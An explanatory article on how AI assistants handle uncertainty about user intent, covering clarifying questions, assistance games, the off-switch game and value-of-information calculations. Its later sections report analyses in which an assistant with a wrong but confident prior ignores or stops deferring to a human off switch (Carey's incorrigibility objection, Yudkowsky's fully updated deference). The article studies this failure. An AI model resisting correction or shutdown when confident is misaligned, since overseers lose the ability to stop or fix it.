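# Whether AI assistants ask when they are unsure what a user wants

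## What users ask for, what they want, and how an assistant can respond

An AI assistant is a program, nowadays nearly always built on a large language model, that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. These requests often leave open what the user wants. Suppose a user types "send the report to Alex" and has two contacts called Alex. The user writes to the first more often, so the assistant estimates a 70% probability that the user means the first Alex and a 30% probability that the user means the second. The request is what the user typed, and the intent (θ in formulas) is what the user wants, in this case for the report to reach one particular Alex. An assistant that cannot tell which of several intents lies behind a request faces intent uncertainty, and it can respond in four broad ways.

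| Response | What the assistant does | If the user meant the first Alex (70%) | If the user meant the second Alex (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Sends the report to the first Alex and does not mention the second | The job is done at once | The wrong person has the report, and the user may never find out |
| Ask | Replies "Which Alex do you mean?" | The right person gets it, one exchange later | The right person gets it, one exchange later |
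| Hedge | Sends it to the first Alex and states that assumption | The job is done at once, with a line more to read | The wrong person has the report, but the user knows and can send it again |
| Defer | Prepares the email to the first Alex and holds it until the user approves | The user approves | The user corrects the address, provided they look at it |

An assistant can also hedge by covering both readings and sending the report to both people the user might have meant. This is nearly harmless with a lunch menu, but with a salary review it turns a 30% chance of a leak into a certainty.

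An assistant asks a clarifying question to learn what the user means, whereas it defers to get permission to act. The two look alike because in both cases the assistant waits for the user's reply before sending an email. But an assistant that is certain which Alex the user means might still wait for approval, because a sent email is hard to take back.

Guessing is not a mistake in itself. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, score assistants on whether they ask when a message lacks crucial information, and they take asking to be the response that generally leaves the user more in control. They also grant that an experienced user may know perfectly well how loose a prompt is, and may prefer the most useful single reply to a delay. (Their benchmark also has a measure with "defer" in its name. It concerns something else, namely whether an assistant leaves a decision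 such as quitting a job to the person who has to live with it.)

### Ambiguity, missing details and missing knowledge

The Alex request is ambiguous because it has two plausible readings, each complete as it stands. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example throughout, "What is the capital of Georgia?" The answer is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state.

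An underspecified request leaves out information that the assistant needs to carry it out well. The query "who sings this", which Lee and colleagues found in a log of real web searches, has a plain meaning but doesn't identify the song. The assistant has no short list of candidates to offer, so the user has to supply the missing information. The line between underspecified and ambiguous requests is not sharp. "Who was the president?", an example from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), leaves out the year, and one can describe it equally well as having one reading with a gap or many readings, one for each year. Researchers use both terms loosely, and Lee and colleagues classify "who sings this" as ambiguous.

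Not knowing a fact is a different problem from being unsure what the user wants. "What is the Greek word for city state?" has one reading and one answer, *polis*. If a model cannot produce the answer, asking the user a question would not help, because the user asked in order to find out. The model has to look the word up or tell the user that it cannot answer.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model is unsure what a question means or unsure of the answer. One common way to detect ambiguity is to have a model answer the same question several times and treat widely varying answers as a sign that the question is unclear. Lee and colleagues object that this mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that makes facts up will give varying answers to a clear question, while a model whose training text covered only one of two namesakes may give the same answer every time to an ambiguous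 one. Answers can also vary without conflicting. For example, a model asked where the Colosseum is might answer Rome, Italy or Europe, all of which are true.

### How often requests are unclear

People often ask questions that have more than one plausible answer, at least in web search. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, from a collection that earlier researchers had treated as having one answer per question. They paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When workers found several, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that each rewrite had only one answer. In the development and test portions of the data, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer. The share was 47% in the training portion, where Min and colleagues assigned only one worker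 to each question, which they say led to more missed answers. Much of the later research on clarifying questions uses this dataset.

Some of its questions resemble the Alex case. The answer to "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" (a sack is a kind of tackle in American football) is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III. In a sample of 100 that Min and colleagues sorted by type, 23% were confusions over which person or thing the user meant, and 39% were confusions over events. For example, two characters in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so a question about the season of their wedding has two answers.

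Many of these questions look clear until somebody researches them. A user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out probably doesn't know that it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Users can't specify which date they want if they don't know there are two, and an assistant without the facts can't spot the ambiguity either. People also word requests loosely because leaving things out is efficient when the listener can fill them in from context, as Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) note in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. A colleague at the next desk would probably know which Alex the user means, but language models serve a wide public and often lack that context.

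The figure of over half is probably too high. Lee and colleagues reviewed 1,679 of the AmbigQA questions with a stricter test, which counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. They moved 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. One of the 206 asks where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and the workers had answered with a peak, a state and a country. About a third of the questions originally labeled ambiguous were relabeled unambiguous. If the same held across the whole dataset, the share of ambiguous questions would drop from over half to around a third. This estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues first removed questions whose answers change over time and chose their sample partly to balance the categories.

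This test suits questions of fact, where one reply can give the peak, the state and the country without misleading anyone, but it leaves out much that matters to an assistant. "How should I organize my desk?" counts as unambiguous because all the sensible suggestions are compatible, yet the best one for a watchmaker is unlikely to be the best for a tax adviser. Search queries are also short messages to a machine that traditionally could not ask questions, and people may well write more carefully, or less, to an assistant that can. The AmbigQA percentages do not carry over to requests such as the Alex one, but they make it hard to dismiss unclear wording as rare.

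Researchers have used the same questions to develop two different remedies. Min and colleagues wanted a system to hedge by returning every answer with the rewritten question it belongs to, specifically to avoid prolonging the user's search with clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question that a language model drafted and people corrected, so that the user's reply can identify which answer to give.

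### How developers make an assistant

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, explained the process to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) uses ChatGPT as its example and describes three stages.

The first is text prediction. Developers run a large amount of text through a neural network, several hundred billion words in ChatGPT's case, and adjust the network's parameters until it is good at assigning a high probability to the next word. After "happy", for example, "birthday" should get a high probability and "under" a low one. At this point the network does little besides continue text. Given the Alex request, it might produce the next line of an office email thread.

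The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate sample answers. Developers pay people to hold conversations in pairs, one playing the user and the other the machine, and train the network on the results. Russell says the "user" mainly asks questions and the "machine" mainly answers them. The network learns patterns from these conversations, presumably including how often the person playing the machine asked a question back.

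The third stage is feedback training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. People rank several possible responses to the same message by criteria such as accuracy and politeness. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response raters would prefer, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. They use a reward model because the adjustment involves far more responses than people could rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that raters usually see the conversation so far and compare only candidates for the next message. They suspect that this teaches assistants to guess, but that claim needs separate evidence.

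Since that testimony, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check has become a major part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from numerical rewards for good and bad behaviour. For these tasks, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. No human rates the attempts. In the simplest version, the task's writer has already fixed what counts as success, and there is no user to answer a clarifying question.

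When researchers need a user to reply to the assistant during training or testing, they often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and has the hidden intent in its instructions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the user's reply based on the original question, the assistant's clarifying question and the answer that this particular user wanted. They instructed it not to reply if the clarifying question didn't address the ambiguity, and they counted any reply that gave away the answer as a failure. In the Alex case, a simulator with the second Alex as its hidden intent could reply usefully to "Which Alex?" but not to "Shall I attach it as a PDF?"

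A simulated user of this kind is unusually easy to serve because it has one definite intent, replies at once, and never quits out of irritation. Results from simulators are therefore better evidence of whether a question gets the right information than of whether a person would tolerate being asked.

### Russell's criticism of fixed objectives

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that what he calls the standard model of AI design is a mistake. In this model, people give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. People can state an objective completely and correctly for a board game, but for very little in ordinary life. A machine that treats its stated objective as certain also has no reason to check whether the statement was right. Russell would have machines pursue people's preferences while being uncertain what those are. Everything people do then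 counts as evidence about their preferences, and he explicitly includes commands and requests. On this view, "send the report to Alex" is evidence about the user's intent, to weigh along with whatever else the assistant has to go on.

Russell argues that if a machine has no way to learn more, its uncertainty makes no practical difference, because it can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as though it were a fixed goal. For an assistant that must send the report now, and for which either mistake would be equally bad, this means sending it to the first Alex, as an assistant with no doubts would. Uncertainty about the objective starts to change behaviour when more evidence is available, and an assistant in conversation with its user can nearly always get more by asking. Russell and his collaborators formalised this idea as the assistance game, in which a human and a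 machine share one reward and only the human knows what it depends on.

This criticism applies a little less neatly to language models, since nobody writes down an objective for them as one would for a chess program. But Russell argued in his testimony that a network trained to imitate human writing may pick up the goals behind the writing, such as persuading a reader, and that nobody has a way to find out which goals it has picked up. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report on a 2024 event, he described trying to write objectives down as hopeless and training language models to imitate people as even worse.

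Feedback training is closer to the standard model, because it trains the assistant to maximise a score from a reward model. But a fixed score can still favour asking. If raters mostly prefer "Which Alex do you mean?" to a silent guess, the reward model will score the question highly, and training will tend to produce an assistant that asks, even if nobody has built in an explicit estimate of what users might want. Training could equally produce an assistant that guesses, if raters prefer guesses. The design of the training does not determine which of the two developers get.

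Only observation can show whether assistants trained in this way act as if they were unsure what the user wants. An assistant that does would ask, hedge or defer more readily when it is 70% sure than when it is 99% sure, and more readily when the stakes are higher, as with a salary review compared with a lunch menu. An assistant that asks about everything, or never asks, would not meet this standard.

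## What assistance-game theory tells an uncertain assistant to do

In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Researchers work out which behaviour earns the most reward on average, without building in a rule about when to ask a question or hold back. Asking turns out to be the best choice in some situations and a waste of time in others.

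Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, formulated an early version of the assistance game with programs such as desktop assistants in mind. In one test case, a user clicks through a tree of folders toward a destination the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant can offer shortcuts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the more general definition that later work builds on. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. The 2014 model treats the human as part of the assistant's surroundings, with fixed habits that need not be sensible, whereas the 2016 definition treats the human as a second decision-maker, who may go out of their way to be understood.

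### The parts of the game

The definition has eight parts. The right-hand column applies them to the request "send the report to Alex" from a user with two contacts named Alex.

| Part | Meaning | In the Alex case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Who has the report, and the conversation so far |
| A_H | The human's possible actions | Typing a request, answering a question, cancelling |
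| A_R | The assistant's possible actions | Sending, drafting, asking, doing nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A sent email stays sent |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which only the human sees | The first Alex or the second |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | High if the right Alex gets the report, low if the wrong one does |
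| P_0(s, θ) | The prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and θ, and which both players know | 70% for the first Alex, 30% for the second |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | A report that arrives later is worth slightly less |

At the start, chance picks a state and a θ according to the prior. At each step, both players act, see what the other did and collect the reward. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of several, in every situation. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

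E[ Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

θ can be much richer than a choice between two contacts. For a programming task it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, restate the game for language models. Their θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language, the actions include messages, and the reward subtracts what it costs the user to read questions and write answers.

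In an assistance game, the assistant aims to get the human what the human wants, without coming to want the same things for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, which shouldn't make the robot want coffee too. They contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to find incentives for an employee who has their own desires. The assistant has no such competing desires, so things go wrong only because it doesn't know θ.

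### How a request changes the assistant's belief

The assistant starts from the prior and revises its probabilities each time the human does something. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each θ is proportional to the old one multiplied by how likely a human with that θ would have been to act in this way:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Here b is the assistant's belief and π_H is the human's policy. Suppose the 70% for the first Alex reflects only how often the user writes to each of them. Suppose also that a user who meant the first Alex would type the bare name 90% of the time, while one who meant the second would do so 40% of the time and otherwise add the surname. The two products are 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum gives 16% for the second Alex and 84% for the first, up from 70% because the user left out the surname.

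The 90% and 40% depend on how users expect the assistant to interpret their words, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why this matters with an example. A human makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The assistant watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Let θ be 0.49, so that the human likes staples slightly better. A human who ignored the assistant would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51 for making one of each and 92(1 − θ) for making two staples. In the best pair of policies, the human therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Adding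 a surname for the assistant's benefit is a similar small sacrifice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then collected reward there on its own. In one example run, a human who simply performed well went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A human who chose an informative route visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot missed out on significantly less reward after the informative routes.

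These results require the two players to understand each other well. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best strategy generally depends on the assistant's current belief as well as on θ. The human can calculate that belief because both players know the prior. A real user can't do this, and may not even know whether the assistant has noticed that there are two Alexes.

### From a game to a decision under uncertainty

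Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that finding the best pair of policies is of limited use when nobody can program the user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the human and the assistant each learn a good policy without central coordination. But the human in that game also follows one of the paper's algorithms, which real users won't do.

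The usual simplification is to fix the human's policy, which means assuming a specific model of how users with each θ behave. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, and it can see everything relevant except θ. If it asks a question, the probability of each answer depends on θ, much as a thermometer reading depends on the temperature. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the assistant's task is now equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting when part of the world's state is hidden.

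A POMDP lets us define the value of a question precisely. An action's value is the reward it brings now plus the reward the assistant can expect afterwards, given what it will know by then. A question brings no immediate reward, and usually a small penalty, but it can raise the reward the assistant expects later. The assistant doesn't need to remember the whole conversation, because the state of the world and its current belief about θ contain everything that matters for choosing the best action.

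The action that the theory recommends can be hard to compute. Fern and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, so nobody expects to find a method that solves every case quickly. Their proof uses a strange user whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late, and they say that realistic users are unlikely to be like this. Still, real systems have to approximate, because no assistant could list every intent that a person might express in English and keep a probability for each.

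### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained its argument on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. Many people imagine a helpful AI system as two separate modules, one that estimates what the human wants and another that acts on that estimate. Shah calls this reward learning. In what he calls assistance, a single module does both, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

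His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The assistance robot can make the crust, ask Alice which filling she wants when she gets home, and then add it. The reward-learning robot can't make this plan because the module that acts can't ask questions. It has to start from the estimate it receives, and a guess at the filling will probably be wrong.

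The pie plan involves three behaviours, and each follows from the way a POMDP values actions.

The robot asks because the answer will change what it does. If Alice is equally likely to want any of the three pie fillings, the robot will guess right a third of the time, but it will choose right every time if it hears her answer first. In the Alex case, asking raises the chance of success from 70% to 100% if the user answers correctly. If Alice liked all three pies equally, asking would gain her nothing, and the best policy would be not to ask.

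Waiting is worthwhile when the robot expects to learn more about what Alice wants. It earns no reward by doing nothing, but it will be able to choose better in the evening, when Alice is home. Fern and colleagues include a do-nothing action for moments when the available help would be worse than none. If the robot had to deliver the pie before Alice came home, it would have no reason to wait and should guess.

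The robot starts with the crust, which is useful whatever Alice wants. If it added the cherries first, her answer would be useless. An email assistant can likewise attach the report and write the covering note before it knows which Alex the user means, since both would get the same message, but it can't undo sending the email.

The definition of the game includes none of these behaviours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about learning in general, arguing that the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn because both receive the same reward, although neither teaching nor learning is a stated objective.

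The single-module design also limits the assistant to questions that could affect its plans. Shah imagines a household robot whose only task at first is to find out what its owner wants. It reasonably asks when they like to have dinner, but then asks what colour they would paint the house and where they would hide if aliens landed. All three answers would reduce its uncertainty about θ, but a single-module robot would not ask about aliens until there was some sign of them. It can also learn without asking. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas a reward learner has to watch the whole demonstration before it can help with the next pie.

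Shah says the paper describes what an ideal assistant would do, not how to build one. He also distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves once trained. Training on human feedback could produce an assistant of either design.

### Waiting for approval: the off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask why a machine would let a human stop it. Their assistant is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

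Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the human never makes a mistake, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Waiting beats acting by 4, the harm the human prevents (0.4 × 10), and beats switching off by 6, the benefit the human allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait as the smaller of these two margins. They prove that if the human never errs, this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for asking. If the human presses the off switch, the assistant learns that U is below zero, and free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse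 off on average.

This result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human flipped a coin, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the assistant would do better to act. If the human approved everything, waiting would be worth 2, the same as acting, so the approval step would make no difference.

Most people fall in between. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Each mistake lowers the reward by 10, either by blocking a benefit or by permitting a harm, so the expected reward from waiting is 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 expected from acting without waiting only if e is below 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, an assistant that maximises the human's reward will act without waiting.

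The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the assistant would be wrong if it acted. The two match whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, so in those cases the assistant should wait if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Suppose instead that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, as might be true of sending out a salary review. Acting is worth −1, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 9 − 19e, so waiting is best for any e below about 0.47. With equal stakes and the same 90% confidence, the limit would be 0.1. Under the theory, the assistant should therefore defer more when a mistake would do more damage, even without a separate rule about dangerous actions.

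Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people are likely to choose wrongly only when little is at stake. The probability that the human lets the action go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human errs 27% of the time when U is 10 or −10 and 48% of the time when it is 1 or −1. This may suit someone who thinks harder about bigger decisions. It doesn't suit a user who has approved forty harmless actions in a row and clicks again without reading, since that user's mistakes have nothing to do with the stakes. Other models are harsher. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game for representing an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. That person would always choose wrongly, and in the example above waiting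 for them would be worth −4.

### Does the human know what they want?

In both games the human knows θ, or at least recognises a good action on seeing one. Many users do neither. For example, a user might ask for the release date of the first Harry Potter film without knowing that it has two release dates. A clarifying question could still help such users decide what they want, but the basic game leaves out that process.

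Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that methods for inferring preferences can fail when people are still learning what they want. They study a robot that helps a human with a bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options and learns from experience how rewarding each one is. The human's early choices are partly experiments, so an assistant that took every choice as a settled preference would infer the wrong preferences. They therefore extend the theory to include the human's learning in the game. The original definition also keeps θ constant, which is reasonable for one email but less so for an assistant that somebody uses for years.

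Even a user who knows θ may express it badly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares an assistant that follows every order exactly with one that treats orders as evidence of θ. The first can do no better than the orders it receives. The second can correct the user's mistakes, but it can also override an order the user meant. Which is better depends on how well the assistant understands the user.

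Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varied how competent the robot assumed the human to be. The robot did best when it expected a competent human who sometimes made mistakes. It learned nothing if it regarded the human's behaviour as random. It also did worse if it expected perfection, because many different preferences would have led a perfect human along the same route, and it couldn't tell them apart. The human was simulated, however, and Laidlaw and colleagues caution that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could perform poorly with real people.

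### Does the prior include the right answer?

Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so an intent that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose the user means a third Alex, whose address is in an account the assistant can't see, so the assistant considers only the two it knows about. It drafts an email to the first Alex and waits, and the user cancels it.

Suppose the assistant believes that users cancel a correct email 5% of the time and a wrong one 95% of the time. Multiplying these by its earlier probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the first Alex and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the second. The correction has made the assistant more confident, from 70% sure that the user means the first Alex to 89% sure that the user means the second, which is also wrong.

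In the off-switch game the consequences are more serious. If a programming error leaves the assistant certain that a harmful action is worth +10, it will treat any attempt to stop it as a human mistake. If it expects the human to err with probability e, it values waiting at 10 × (1 − e) and acting at 10, so it acts whenever e is above zero. Ryan Carey raised this kind of objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), where "incorrigibility" means resistance to correction and CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. People want an off switch largely in case the designers have made a mistake, but a mistake in the assistant's prior can remove its reason to let them use the switch.

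In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a player called Nature draws U from a probability distribution that both the human and the robot know. The robot's prior is therefore correct by assumption. The developer of a real assistant has to supply a prior, and the formal proofs don't address how to do that.

Defenders of the theory can reply that this is a reason to build assistants with broader priors. *The Off-Switch Game* does recommend "an appropriate level of uncertainty" but doesn't explain how to achieve it. Language models may make this easier. Fern and colleagues assumed somebody would give the assistant a finite list of goals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead have a language model propose possible intents from the conversation, and it can propose new ones after each message. If the user cancels both drafts, such an assistant could propose a third Alex. But Nguyen-Hien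 and colleagues warn that the probabilities may be unreliable, because the probabilities a language model assigns to text often shift with typos or length.

Hadfield-Menell has also endorsed a more modest claim for the theory. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he agreed with the host's suggestion that it offers a method of analysis that draws designers' attention to the difficulty of specifying what they want and leads them toward AI that checks in with people. A wrong prior weakens that claim less than it weakens a guarantee of safety.

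### What happens when the assistant becomes sure?

The assistant waits because it is uncertain, and every answer or correction reduces that uncertainty. The table shows a case where an action is worth either +10 or −10 and the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | Wait |
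| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where the assistant is certain of U, waiting is optimal only when the human never errs. They consider this sensible and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

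Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes what he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once an assistant expects to learn nothing more from people about what they want, it no longer has a reason to let them overrule it. This is harmful if the assistant has reached the wrong conclusion, perhaps because its prior excluded the truth, since it will be just as certain as if it were right and will stop deferring when correction matters most.

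*The Off-Switch Game* contains a partial reply. An assistant can know what the user wants without knowing everything that bears on it. For example, it may be sure which Alex the user means, while the user has just heard that this Alex is leaving for a competitor. The value of sending the report is then still uncertain, and waiting can be worthwhile. This reply works as long as the user knows relevant things that the assistant doesn't, which is likely to be a long time for an email assistant. It works less well for a system that knows far more than its users about nearly everything.

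The other reply is that an assistant should act when its confidence is justified, and the arithmetic supports this. An email assistant that still asked "Which Alex?" at 99.9% confidence would be tiresome. But the assistant calculates with its own confidence and can't determine from the calculation whether that confidence is justified. Developers who want an assistant to stop on command even when it is sure and the user may be mistaken need a mechanism other than uncertainty about θ. One earlier proposal was to adjust the machine's objective so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that approach had been a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

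## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Even a useful question takes up the user's time, so an assistant has to weigh what it would gain from the answer against the trouble of asking. Decision theorists call that gain the value of information. It is the reward the assistant can expect if it chooses its action after hearing the answer, minus the reward it can expect from the best action it could take now. For a question q with possible answers a,

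VoI(q) = Σ_a P(a | q) × max_x E[R(x, θ) | a] − max_x E[R(x, θ)]

where x stands for any action open to the assistant and R(x, θ) is the reward from that action when the user's intent is θ. In the first term the assistant can choose a different action for each answer. In the second it has to settle on one action while still unsure of θ. If the same action is best whatever the user replies, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing. The assistant should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c, the cost of the question to the user.

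### The price of "Which Alex?"

In the earlier example, "send the report to Alex", suppose there is a 70% chance that the user means the first Alex. Suppose also that sending the report to the right Alex is worth 10 and that the user answers questions correctly. Asking is then worth 10 − c. The value of guessing depends on what happens after a wrong guess.

| If the wrong Alex gets the report | Value of guessing | Ask if |
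|---|---|---|
| The outcome is worth 0 and is final | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | c < 3 |
| The user corrects it at cost k and still gets the full 10 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − k) = 10 − 0.3k | c < 0.3k |
| Nobody can recall the message, and the outcome is worth −20 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 | c < 9 |

Each limit is the 30% chance of a wrong guess multiplied by how much worse a wrong guess is than a right one. That difference is 10, k and 30 respectively.

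The middle row covers much of what people do with chat assistants, such as asking for a draft and then asking for changes. If correcting a wrong guess takes the user no more effort than answering a question, the assistant should never ask, because the user would have to answer every question but correct only the wrong guesses.

In the last row, the question becomes more valuable as the mistake gets worse, but only up to a point. If the wrong message is worth less than about −23, guessing is worse than sending nothing, which is worth 0, so an assistant that couldn't ask would leave the report unsent and avoid the risk of a leak. The question is then worth 10, the value of getting the report delivered, however bad a leak would be.

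The answer also has to be informative. If one user in five replies "whatever you think", the question in the first row is worth 2.4 instead of 3. All of these limits assume that somebody has put the user's annoyance and the value of a delivered report on the same scale, which is harder to do for a real assistant than in an example.

### Early programs that weighed up asking

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning in 1999 to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that made appointments from email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. Acting has an expected value of

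p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

and there is a matching formula for doing nothing. The two are equal at some threshold probability, and the program should act only above it. If an unwanted appointment window annoys the user exactly as much as a wanted one helps, the threshold is 50%. If it annoys them three times as much, the threshold is 75%.

LookOut prepared a tentative appointment when it was confident, asked whether the user wanted one when it was less sure, and otherwise did nothing. Horvitz's design principles include considering "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly", and LookOut was built to limit this disruption. If the user ignored its question, it waited, longer when p was higher, then apologised and disappeared. If it couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

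LookOut's question was more or less fixed. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) studied how to choose among many possible questions. In their example, someone asks a web forum for help with a setting in Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A helper could ask which version of Ubuntu they have, what make their wifi card is, or whether they are running one specific build on one type of processor. The first question is useful and easy to answer. The second probably has nothing to do with the problem. The third is relevant, but the likely reply is "no", which rules out almost nothing.

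Rao and Daumé score a question by imagining the replies:

score(q) = Σ_a P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

Here U measures how much more complete the post would be with answer a added. They trained neural networks to estimate both parts from 77,097 posts on three technical help sites, each with a clarifying question and the author's reply. For a new post, the networks ranked the questions people had asked about the ten most similar posts. Technical experts judged 500 examples, with two experts for each. At least one of the two had called the top-ranked question the best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't use the formula and 17.5% for a random choice.

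That is a small advantage, and there was no statistically significant difference between the neural networks once Rao and Daumé removed the question originally asked from the candidates. The experts rarely agreed on a single best question but usually found each other's choices acceptable, so it may be enough for an assistant to avoid questions like the one about wifi. Rao and Daumé's system learned U from the questions people had asked, without checking whether the answers helped anybody solve the problem. It only ranked questions and didn't decide whether to ask one.

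### Information gain

Many methods choose questions by a different measure, expected information gain. This is the amount of uncertainty that the answer should remove, whether or not the assistant will do anything differently. Researchers measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible intents. Entropy is 0 bits when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two intents are equally likely. At 70/30 it is 0.88 bits, and a correct answer to "Which Alex?" removes all of it. The information gain is therefore 0.88 bits in every row of the table above, even though the question is worth 3 in the first row and 9 in the last.

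The two measures can also rank questions differently. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants Alex to comment on the report or just to file it, and thinks the two equally likely. Asking would gain a full bit of information, more than asking "Which Alex?" would. But if the assistant would send the same file with the same covering note either way, the answer is worth nothing. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask why the user is sending the report before asking which Alex should get it.

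Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are the same when asking carries no penalty, the assistant learns nothing from acting, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the user's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an assistant whose only goal is to become certain of what the user wants.

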